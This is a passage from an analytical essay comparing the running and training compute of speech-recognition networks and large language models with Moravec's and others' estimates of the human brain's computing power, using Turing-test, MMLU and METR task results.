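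The language models mattered because the acoustic networks had usually found the right words already. For each stretch of speech, Xiong and colleagues used the reference transcript to pick the most accurate of the 500 candidates from a single ResNet. The error rate was then 2.7% on Switchboard and 4.9% on CallHome, lower than the best human results. This figure, called the oracle error rate, is only a limit because a system in real use has no reference transcript, but it shows that most of the system's errors came from choosing wrongly between plausible sentences. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) concerns attempts to lower it further.

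Choosing the more plausible sentence takes knowledge of language, so a compute estimate for transcription should include some of the brain's language areas, as Drexler's did. The 1% figure may therefore be too small.

### A much smaller network

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, had already matched people on easier recordings. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a network that turns sound directly into letters, with a simple language model that helps correct them. For comparison, the team paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site to transcribe the same clips. Two workers transcribed each clip, taking as long as they liked, and the team counted the better attempt.

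| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| News read aloud, 1992 test | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| News read aloud, 1993 test | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Audiobooks, clear | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Audiobooks, harder | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| British and other Commonwealth accents | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| European accents | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| Indian accents | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.8% | 11.8% |
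| Simulated background noise | 45.1% | 31.3% |

The network did better than people on three of the four sets of clear read speech. In Mandarin, its error rate on 100 short voice queries was 3.7%, against 4.0% for five people working together. But people made about half as many errors as the network in noisy places like buses and cafes, and they did better with most accents. Baidu's tests provide little evidence about how well the network handles people talking over each other. The telephone tests don't provide much either, because they keep the two sides of a call on separate channels.

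These gaps date from 2015 and do not show what machines can do in 2026. Error rates were already falling quickly. Baidu's previous system made errors on 68% of the words in real noise, three times as many as Deep Speech 2.

The English network has 100 million weights and processes every third slice of sound. If a slice lasts 10 milliseconds, as in Microsoft's system, the compute is:

100 million weights × 2 FLOPs × 33 steps per second = 6.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s

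That is about 7,000 MIPS, or 60 times the computing power of Sphinx II. Moravec was therefore right, at least for this kind of program, that human performance would take more computing power than Sphinx II had, but the budget of 1,000,000 MIPS was almost 9,000 times what Sphinx II had.

This count leaves out the language model, which mostly looks up values in a large table instead of calculating. In Mandarin, the simplest version of the search needed more than a million look-ups per 40 milliseconds of speech. Baidu cut this about 150-fold with almost no loss of accuracy. A slightly less accurate version of the Mandarin system could serve ten users at once on one graphics card, with a typical delay of 44 milliseconds after each person stopped speaking.

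The network's accuracy depended on its training data as well as the compute used to run it. Baidu trained networks with 68 million weights, which all take the same compute to run, on different amounts of speech. The error rate on ordinary recordings was 29.2% with 120 hours of training speech and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. Increasing the network's size from 18 million to 100 million weights lowered the error rate by only about a quarter. Moravec's pattern of programs improving as computers got faster probably held for speech partly because faster computers made it possible to train networks on more recordings.

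### Drexler's comparison

Drexler used Deep Speech 2 to ask whether a 1 PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) machine has more computing power than a brain. Nvidia sold a machine of about that speed for $150,000 in 2017. Drexler's method compares two fractions.

1. Deep Speech 2 needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker, which is a millionth of the machine.
2. The relevant cortex is at least 1% of the brain, and a task like Deep Speech 2's might use 10% of it, which is a thousandth of the brain.
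3. The same task therefore takes a thousand times as large a share of the brain as of the machine, so the machine has about a thousand times the brain's capacity.

This puts the brain at 10^12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of Moravec's figure. Drexler made similar comparisons for other tasks and got ratios of about 100 between the computing power of a 1 PFLOP/s machine and that of the brain. As a check, he used Moravec's retina estimate and got a ratio of 10. He thought the true ratio was probably above 100, because most brain tissue is presumably less active than a working retina. He concluded that 1 PFLOP/s machines probably match or exceed the brain in raw computing power.

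His figure for Deep Speech 2 seems too low. With 6.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s instead of 10^9, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 150, and the brain's computing power rises to almost 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. His conclusion still holds by a wide margin. For the machine to fall short of the brain, transcribing speech would have to take less than seven millionths of the brain's activity, equivalent to about 600,000 of its 86 billion neurons, which seems implausibly few.

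The choice of system is a more serious problem. Microsoft's 2016 system used perhaps 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the middle of its estimated range. If its task also takes a thousandth of the brain, the brain's computing power is 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the machine has only a quarter of it. Drexler could reasonably reply that Microsoft's system was wasteful and that the smaller network, Deep Speech 2, shows how little compute is enough. But Deep Speech 2 did much worse than people in noise, so it didn't do the auditory cortex's whole job.

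The estimate that speech recognition uses a thousandth of the brain is also only a judgement, as Drexler acknowledged. As with naming objects in pictures, no part of the brain does only this job. Drexler argued that loose limits on the share are good enough because the ratios are so large. His argument works if the brain's other functions can run as efficiently on a computer as transcription does. Speech recognition can't show that they can, because engineers may have automated the easier tasks first.

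### Scoring the budget

| System | Human level on | Estimated MIPS | Compared with 1,000,000 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2, 2015 | Clear read speech | 7,000 | About 1/150 |
| Four recurrent networks, 2016 | Telephone calls, almost | 42,000 to 3 million | 1/24 to 3 times |
| Microsoft's full system, 2016 | Telephone calls, against ordinary professionals | 1 million to 12 million | 1 to 12 times |
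| Microsoft's full system, 2017 | Switchboard, against the best checked transcript | 2 million to 20 million | 2 to 20 times |

For telephone conversations, the first-success compute is a hit over nearly all of its estimated range, but this depends on the 1% share. A 3% share would still give a hit, but with a 0.1% share, Microsoft's 2016 system would have used 10 to 120 times the budget.

Matching the human pace makes little difference here, unlike in image recognition. Appen's transcribers took about 15 times as long as the recordings lasted, including the time spent checking. At their speed, a machine would need a fifteenth of the compute, so Microsoft's 2016 system would need between 70,000 and 800,000 MIPS. Most of that range is still within a factor of ten of the budget.

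The least compute known to match people depends on the kind of speech. For clear reading, Deep Speech 2 used about 7,000 MIPS, or 1/150 of the budget, so the budget narrowly missed as an estimate but still holds as an upper limit. Newer networks may well need less compute for the same accuracy, since Baidu was trying to lower the error rate, not to find the smallest network that could match people.

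The minimum compute for human-level transcription of conversation is much less certain, because it depends on how efficiently a program can choose between candidate sentences. None of the 2016 and 2017 systems matched Appen's transcribers on calls between friends and relatives, so they give no figure for the compute needed to meet that stricter standard.

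## How does the running compute of language models compare with the whole-brain figure?

The language models whose sizes are public need less than a twentieth of Moravec's whole-brain figure of 10^14 FLOP/s to run at the pace of ordinary conversation. One of them passed a controlled Turing test in 2025 at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so Moravec's figure holds as an upper limit for conversation. It probably also holds for the longest professional tasks that machines can do, but the companies behind the best models don't publish the models' sizes.

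### What the comparison assumes

We can't measure what share of the brain language uses, so the whole-brain figure is only an upper bound on the compute language needs. A conversation can turn to any subject, so a speaker may need memory, common sense or a mental picture of a room. The comparison assumes that everything a language model does is part of what one person does.

The whole-brain figure is only a rough ceiling on the compute a language model should need. A person also sees, walks and keeps their balance, and a model that does none of these can easily stay under the ceiling. On the other hand, a model can write in dozens of languages and answer exam questions in more subjects than anyone has studied. If a model exceeded the ceiling, a defender of Moravec could reasonably attribute the excess to this extra breadth.

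### Two operations per weight

The rule of two FLOPs per active weight for each token holds because each weight (also called a parameter) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The running compute is therefore:

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active weights × tokens per second

A model with 100 billion active weights that writes 50 tokens per second, a common speed for a chatbot, needs 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth of Moravec's figure. People usually talk at two or three words per second, which is at most about four tokens, since four tokens make about three English words. At that pace the same model needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 1/125 of Moravec's figure. Reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one, but this doesn't double the total, because in a conversation one person usually listens while the other talks.

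The formula counts only active weights because many recent models leave most of their weights unused when processing a token. In these "mixture-of-experts" models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a selector picks a few of them for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes one such model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active. Kimi K3 therefore does about 1/27 of the computing it would do if it used every weight.

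### Models of known and unknown size

The table applies the formula to models from 2020 to 2026. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, and Meta put the size of Llama-3.1-405B in its name. The size of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The other published sizes come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

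| Model | Total weights | Active weights | FLOP/s at 4 tokens per second | Share of 10^14 | FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1/70 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1/30 | 4 × 10^13 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3 × 10^11 | 1/340 | 3.7 × 10^12 |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.6 × 10^11 | 1/390 | 3.2 × 10^12 |
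| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 10^11 | 1/960 | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.9 × 10^11 | 1/255 | 4.9 × 10^12 |
| K2-Horizon, 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 1.8 × 10^11 | 1/540 | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 8.3 × 10^11 | 1/120 | 10^13 |
| GPT-4, 2023 (unconfirmed size) | 1.8 trillion | At most 1.8 trillion | At most 1.4 × 10^13 | At most 1/7 | At most 1.8 × 10^14 |
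| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 (guess from price) | – | 200 billion | 1.6 × 10^12 | 1/60 | 2 × 10^13 |

The last two rows are much less certain than the others. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives GPT-4 1.8 trillion total weights, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. The figure in the GPT-4 row is based on all of them being active, which is the worst case for Moravec's ceiling.

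The guess for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from Anthropic, is based on its price. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi costs half as much per token as Opus. If price were proportional to compute, Opus would have about twice as many active weights as Kimi. Prices also cover research and profit, so the guess could easily be off by a factor of several. Still, a model would need 12.5 trillion active weights, about 60 times the guess, to reach 10^14 FLOP/s at talking pace.

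GPT-3 used more compute per token than Kimi K3.1 Pro but was far less capable, so running compute predicts ability in language as poorly as it does in chess.

### Long texts, hidden reasoning and teams

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones to determine which are relevant. Each earlier token adds about 4 × layers × width FLOPs, where width is the number of values a layer passes on for each token. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so each earlier token adds about 8.3 million FLOPs.

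At that rate, attention takes as much compute as the weights when the text reaches about 98,000 tokens. That is eight hours of non-stop talk, so attention adds little compute in a short conversation. With a million tokens of text, a model of the same design would need about 11 times as much compute per token. At talking pace, this is still about a third of Moravec's figure. Newer models reduce the compute attention needs, and 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro does so by replacing some full attention layers with sparse ones, which look at only part of the earlier text.

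Hidden reasoning can matter more, because many models now write long working before they answer. Suppose a model with 100 billion active weights writes 5,000 tokens before it answers a question that takes a person ten seconds. To match the person's speed, it would have to write 500 tokens per second, which takes 10^14 FLOP/s, the same as the whole-brain figure. If the person needed ten minutes, 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s would be enough.

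For tasks that involve thinking, it is therefore better to compare totals. The ceiling allows a model this many tokens:

tokens allowed = 10^14 × seconds a person takes ÷ (2 × active weights)

The same approach works for a team of AI agents, meaning copies of a model that work through a job in many steps. The total for a job includes the compute used by every copy. Ten copies of the 100-billion-weight model, each writing 50 tokens per second, together use 10^14 FLOP/s. If they finish in a tenth of the time a person would need, their total compute is a tenth of the ceiling.

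Copies of a model that serve different people should be counted separately. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that one model on one cluster of processors might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. The cluster may have far more computing power than Moravec estimated for the brain, but a comparison with one person should use only the compute for one conversation.

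### Passing for a person in conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research panel. Each interrogator held both conversations at once for five minutes and then judged which one was with the human. Jones and Bergen assigned the opponents at random and registered their hypotheses in advance.

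| System | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When GPT-4.5 adopted it, interrogators picked the model as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual person. Overall, they picked Llama about as often as the actual person. The undergraduates picked it 45% of the time and the online panel 65%.

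Llama's size is public, so its running compute can be compared with the whole-brain figure. At the pace of speech, it needs 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1/30 of that figure. The actual games needed less, since a typical one had only eight messages in about four minutes. The model also had to process its instructions, but it could do that before the game, just as the human participants read theirs.

Moravec (1998) came close to forecasting this in *Power and Presence*, where he expected machines to begin matching people in "more common skills" as general-purpose computers grew beyond Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS. Llama's 3.2 million MIPS is just above that level. But he named no particular skill and gave no upper limit, so a model ten times as large would also have fitted his remark.

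The persona raised Llama's score from 38% to 56% with almost no change in running compute. Even without the persona, Llama evidently had enough computing power to pass but produced the wrong kind of conversation. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that needs hardly any computing, also did slightly better than GPT-4o.

Five minutes of chat is an easy standard in some ways. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games, and they were more accurate when they said something strange or typed a command meant to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's own description more closely, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. They called claims that models had passed premature. But they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so their study shows that the rules and the choice of model matter, not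 that later systems would fail. By the standard used here, Llama reached human level at short conversation, but this is little evidence of whether it could pass as human for a week.

### Exams

The usual test of academic knowledge was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Its creators estimated that specialists answering in their own fields would score about 90%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious.

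DeepSeek-R1, whose size is public, also reached the specialists' level, scoring 90.8% on MMLU according to its developer. If a specialist takes a minute per question, Moravec's ceiling comes to 6 × 10^15 FLOPs per question, enough for R1 to write 81,000 tokens. R1 used an average of 4,585 tokens for a chess move, and even that many for each MMLU question would take less than 6% of that compute.

Later exams are harder but less useful for this comparison. VentureBeat reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 trained to reason before it answers, scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. The questions come from specialists in many fields, and no single person could answer more than a small part of them. A model can therefore answer questions in more fields than any person could and still get most of the exam wrong.

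### Tasks that take hours

The evaluation group METR tests models on longer work, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project.

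Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

Completing half the tasks is a weaker standard than matching the people whose successful attempts set the task times. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a second try would not fix every failure.

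Outsiders can only estimate a limit on the compute a model uses. In 27 hours, a computer at Moravec's figure does 9.7 × 10^18 FLOPs. A model with 200 billion active weights, the rough guess for Opus 5.5, could process about 24 million tokens with that. If it wrote 50 tokens per second for all 27 hours, it would write 4.9 million tokens, a fifth of that number. According to METR, agents usually finish several times faster than people, so they should write fewer tokens than this, though reading files and test results also takes compute.

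An agent could still exceed the limit if it reprocessed its entire record at every step, because a long job could then use up 24 million tokens quickly. Companies avoid most of this reprocessing by storing earlier results.

The numbers are firmer for smaller models, which handle shorter tasks. Wikipedia's *METR* article lists horizons of 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking and 45 minutes for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 5 billion active weights. The next table assumes each model writes 50 tokens per second for as long as the person works, except in the first two rows, which use talking pace and 4,585 tokens per minute, respectively.

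| Standard | Model | Active weights | FLOP/s | Share of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute Turing test | Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1/30 |
| Specialists' level on MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 5.7 × 10^12 | 1/18 |
| 45-minute tasks, half the time | gpt-oss-120b | 5 billion | 5 × 10^11 | 1/200 |
| 58-minute tasks, half the time | Kimi K2 Thinking | 32 billion | 3.2 × 10^12 | 1/30 |
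| 27-hour tasks, half the time | Unpublished size | 200 billion (guess) | 2 × 10^13 | 1/5 |

Open models come close to the best closed models in ability, which suggests that the closed ones are not so much larger as to make the guess of 200 billion badly wrong. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 in October 2026, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. By December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi 93 days behind the closed models. Closed models could be several times larger given a three-month lag, but the lag is no reason to think that they need a hundred times the compute. If the true number were ten times the guess, the 27-hour tasks would take twice Moravec's figure, and a factor of two is within the error of the unit conversion.

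Models seem to do less well on work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

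By some reasonable standards, therefore, language models haven't reached human level in language as a whole. Their remaining failures would be evidence against Moravec's estimate only if a model without them needed more than about 10^15 FLOP/s to run, and nothing in these results suggests that it would. The failures may come from training, since developers find it much easier to train models on work that a program can check.

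### The memory forecast

Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 10^14 bytes. A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2, takes up 10^12 bytes at one byte per weight, a hundredth of his estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 5.6 trillion bytes at two bytes per weight and 1.4 trillion at half a byte, or between 1/18 and 1/70 of his estimate.

These models also need working memory for the text they are processing, but much less than they need for their weights. Llama-3.1-405B stores about half a megabyte per token, so 128,000 tokens take about 66 billion bytes, less than a tenth of what its weights take at two bytes each.

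An estimate of 10^14 bytes is slightly too high for the memory that language needs. It holds as an upper limit, which is the fairer test, because a brain also has to store faces, places, movements and the events of a life, and a model can look up facts it hasn't stored.

How much a model knows depends on more than its memory size. On FACTS Parametric, which tests recall of facts without looking anything up, *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores of 62.6 for the 1.6-trillion-weight Pro model and 33.9 for the 284-billion-weight Flash model. But the older DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 27.1, lower than Flash, even though it has 671 billion weights, more than twice as many.

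Moravec's guess of one byte per synapse was reasonable. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites work that found about 4.7 bits per synapse, a little over half a byte. (Sharma writes "states" instead of "bits", probably by mistake.) With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that gives 6 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 bytes, which Sharma rounds up to 10^15. Simulations need more memory. Carlsmith mentions one by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10^16 bytes to store every synapse. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

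Moravec's ratio of one megabyte per MIPS is harder to test. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* lists an output speed of 32.9 tokens per second for Kimi K3. At that speed, Kimi K3.1 Pro would run at 6.8 million MIPS and have 0.2 to 0.8 megabytes per MIPS, close to Moravec's ratio. But Llama-3.1-405B, at the same speed and one byte per weight, would have only 0.015 megabytes per MIPS. The ratio depends on how many of a model's weights are idle and on its output speed, so Kimi's agreement is mostly luck.

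### Other estimates of the whole brain

The result depends on the whole-brain estimate used for comparison. The table uses Llama running at talking pace for conversation and the guess of 200 billion active weights for 27-hour tasks.

| Whole-brain estimate | FLOP/s | Conversation | 27-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10^12 | 3 times the brain | 20 times the brain |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 1/3 | 2 times the brain |
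| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 1/30 | 1/5 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 | 1/300 | 1/50 |
| Sharma, 2026 | 10^16 | 1/3,000 | 1/500 |

Moravec's 1970s estimate fits the language-model evidence worst, though Llama doesn't quite refute it. Several newer models need less than 10^12 FLOP/s at conversational speed, and one of them might pass the same Turing test. The 1988 figure holds up for conversation but leaves no margin for long tasks.

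Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is higher than Moravec's, which makes it a safer ceiling but a less informative one. A model at talking pace would need 125 trillion active weights to exceed it. Sharma's figure of 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, is safer still but measures something somewhat different. It comes from counting events in neurons, and the total rises as more kinds of event are counted as operations. Moravec's figure is for an efficient program, which could need far less compute.

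Language models are more informative about the highest estimates. Carlsmith gave a probability of less than 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Language models can now hold a short conversation, pass specialists' exams and do many hours of programming on about 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain's abilities required 10^21 FLOP/s, almost all of it would have to go into abilities these models still lack.

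## Does counting training compute change the result?

Moravec's figures cover the compute needed to run a mind but leave out the compute needed to produce it. Counting training compute barely changes the results for chess, images and speech, but it matters a great deal for language. Llama-3.1-405B passed the Turing test while running at 1/30 of the whole-brain figure, but Meta trained it with about 40 times the compute that Moravec's 1998 remarks about training imply.

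This question hardly arises for Deep Blue, because its engineers put in most of its chess knowledge themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used by AI systems, gives no training total for Deep Blue. Image networks, speech networks and language models, however, get nearly all their knowledge from training.

### The factory forecast as a number

Moravec modelled his factory training on existing practice. By 1998, developers already spent months or years training text and speech programs, and each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power would train the robots' programs in the same way.

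He gave no total, but one follows if the robot's computer matches his whole-brain figure and training takes 100 days:

1,000 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOPs

The 100-day training time is an assumption. Three years of training would give a total of 10^25, and a robot with a weaker computer would need a smaller factory machine, so the total is accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

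Even so, 10^24 FLOPs was far beyond any training run in Moravec's day. The best-known learning system of 1997, the LSTM network, took about 3 × 10^13 FLOPs to train by Epoch AI's estimate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. At that pace, training runs would have reached 10^24 FLOPs around 2060. After 2010 the doubling time fell to about six months, and by April 2022 Google's language model PaLM had passed 10^24.

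### Training totals for the four tasks

For image networks, the total depends on the number of pictures and how often the network sees each one. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives this calculation for ResNet-152:

11.4 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million pictures × 128 passes ≈ 10^19 FLOPs

The factor of 3 accounts for adjusting the weights after each picture, which takes about twice as much compute as processing the picture. For Deep Speech 2, which went through 12,000 hours of speech 20 times, OpenAI estimated the training compute at 2.6 × 10^19 operations by counting them and 2.1 × 10^19 from the processor time.

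The same reasoning gives six FLOPs per weight for each token of training text. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large AI systems, multiplies 6 by Llama's 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens to get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

| Task | System | Training FLOPs | Compared with 10^24 | Time at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Largest network of February 2015 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 1/40,000 | 4 minutes |
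| Images | ResNet-152, 2015 | 10^19 | 1/100,000 | 100 seconds |
| Speech | Deep Speech 2, 2015 | 2.1–2.6 × 10^19 | About 1/40,000 | 4 minutes |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0, 2020 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1/260 | 11 hours |
| Chess | Monroe and Chalmers' network, with its training games | 6 × 10^23 | 3/5 | 10 weeks |
| Language | GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1/3 | 5 weeks |
| Language | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 times | 15 months |
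| Language | GPT-4, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 times | 7 years |
| Language | Llama-3.1-405B, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 times | 12 years |
| Language | Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times | 160 years |
| Language | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 (rough guess) | 10^27 | 1,000 times | 300 years |

Most of the other totals come from Epoch AI, and those for closed models are uncertain. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% range of 8 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. For GPT-4.5, which did better than Llama in the Turing test, Epoch AI has published both 2.1 × 10^26 and, in a separate list, 6.4 × 10^25.

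xAI's Grok 4 still has the largest training compute of any model for which Epoch AI gives a total. OpenAI probably exceeded it in 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics processors. If we guess that each processor did 10^15 useful FLOP/s, about the peak speed of Nvidia's older H100 chip, and that training took 100 days, the total comes to nearly 10^27 FLOP.

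The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of also has far more computing power than Moravec's factory machine. It matches about 700,000 H100s, or 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at peak, which is 7,000 times the factory machine's 10^17. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives that number of runs for one month. Moravec's factory machine would need about seven years for one such run.

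All these totals cover only the final training run. Epoch AI points out that companies also use compute for experiments beforehand. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably used more.

### Hanson's objection and Moravec's replies

Hanson objected that faster computers need not speed up fields that lack knowledge. Moravec answered that intelligence needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes", the first for processing and the second for knowledge. Hanson then asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also follow progress in hardware.

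Moravec conceded that if a few researchers were given 100 trillion operations per second overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time.

A few days later Moravec offered a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation and computing power per dollar doubles every year. Full human-level AI arrives in year 20, when a workstation reaches 100 million MIPS. Keeping only ten researchers and giving each of them a supercomputer brings the date forward to year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that the model needed to include the number of trials and the cost of each one.

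The model counts only the compute needed to run the finished AI, although Moravec's paper described factory supercomputers for training. A workstation with 100 million MIPS would take about 100 years to train GPT-3 and more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4. Researchers with only that workstation could have run a language model comfortably in year 20, but they couldn't have trained one.

Hanson was right that knowledge is important. It mattered even in speech recognition, where Baidu's networks improved greatly when they were trained on more speech, though they took no more compute to run.

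But language models learned most of this knowledge from existing text, whereas researchers in knowledge-limited fields had expected someone to encode it. Those researchers attributed their slow progress to how much was left to encode. In the same discussion, Duch mentioned CYC, a project to build a huge knowledge base of common sense. Learning from text takes compute for every token. Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens come to about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, so Moravec's "Terabytes" was about right. His "Teraops" covers running the model but not the 3.8 × 10^25 operations it took to train it on that text. On the whole this favours Moravec, since a field can lack knowledge because it lacks the compute to extract it.

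Moravec was also right to concede that there were other bottlenecks, and he had already met one. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. They communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, twice as fast as his desktop computer. OpenAI describes a similar problem between 2014 and 2016, when spreading training over more processors brought diminishing returns. This limited the value of larger runs until researchers found better ways to divide the work. The smaller final run for GPT-5 may be another case. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learns how to use more compute productively in post-training, the stage that follows the main training on text.

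### The scores with training included

Chess needs no separate training score, because Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 reached champion level without a neural network, which shows that a strong chess program doesn't require a large training run. Learning chess or a similar game from scratch takes a lot of compute, though estimates differ widely. Epoch AI gives 1.1 × 10^20 FLOPs for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing itself. OpenAI's figures imply about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs for the version that played Go. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the earlier AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as an image network that took 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, and it later estimated that AlphaZero reached the same level as AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI's figure probably leaves out the self-play games.

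Writing knowledge into a program by hand also takes computation, done in the programmers' brains. Suppose a chess program takes 50 person-years of work, at 2,000 hours a year. At Moravec's whole-brain figure, the programmers' brains would do 3.6 × 10^22 operations in that time, more than it took to train any of the image or speech networks in the table. Nobody includes this in a program's compute, so programs like Deep Blue appear to need less compute than learned ones.

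For images and speech, the training totals are tiny compared with 10^24 FLOPs. A fairer comparison gives the factory 1,000 times the compute allotted to the single task. With 10^12 FLOP/s for vision or speech, 100 days of factory training comes to about 10^22 FLOPs. The networks of 2015 took between 1/1,000 and 1/300 of that. These totals miss by the tenfold standard, but they are too low rather than too high, so they don't count against the forecast as an upper limit. There is no total for Microsoft's 2016 speech system, but even if it took 100 times as much training as Deep Speech 2, it would still be within 10^22 FLOPs.

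Language is the only one of the four tasks in which training used more than Moravec's forecast implies. DeepSeek-R1, which reached the specialists' level on MMLU, used four times the implied 10^24 and counts as a hit. Llama, which passed the Turing test, used 38 times as much and is a near miss. Grok 4's total would be a miss, but it is weak evidence of the minimum needed, because xAI was trying to build the best model it could and later models usually reach a given level with less training. If the factory ran for three years instead of 100 days, Llama would also be a hit.

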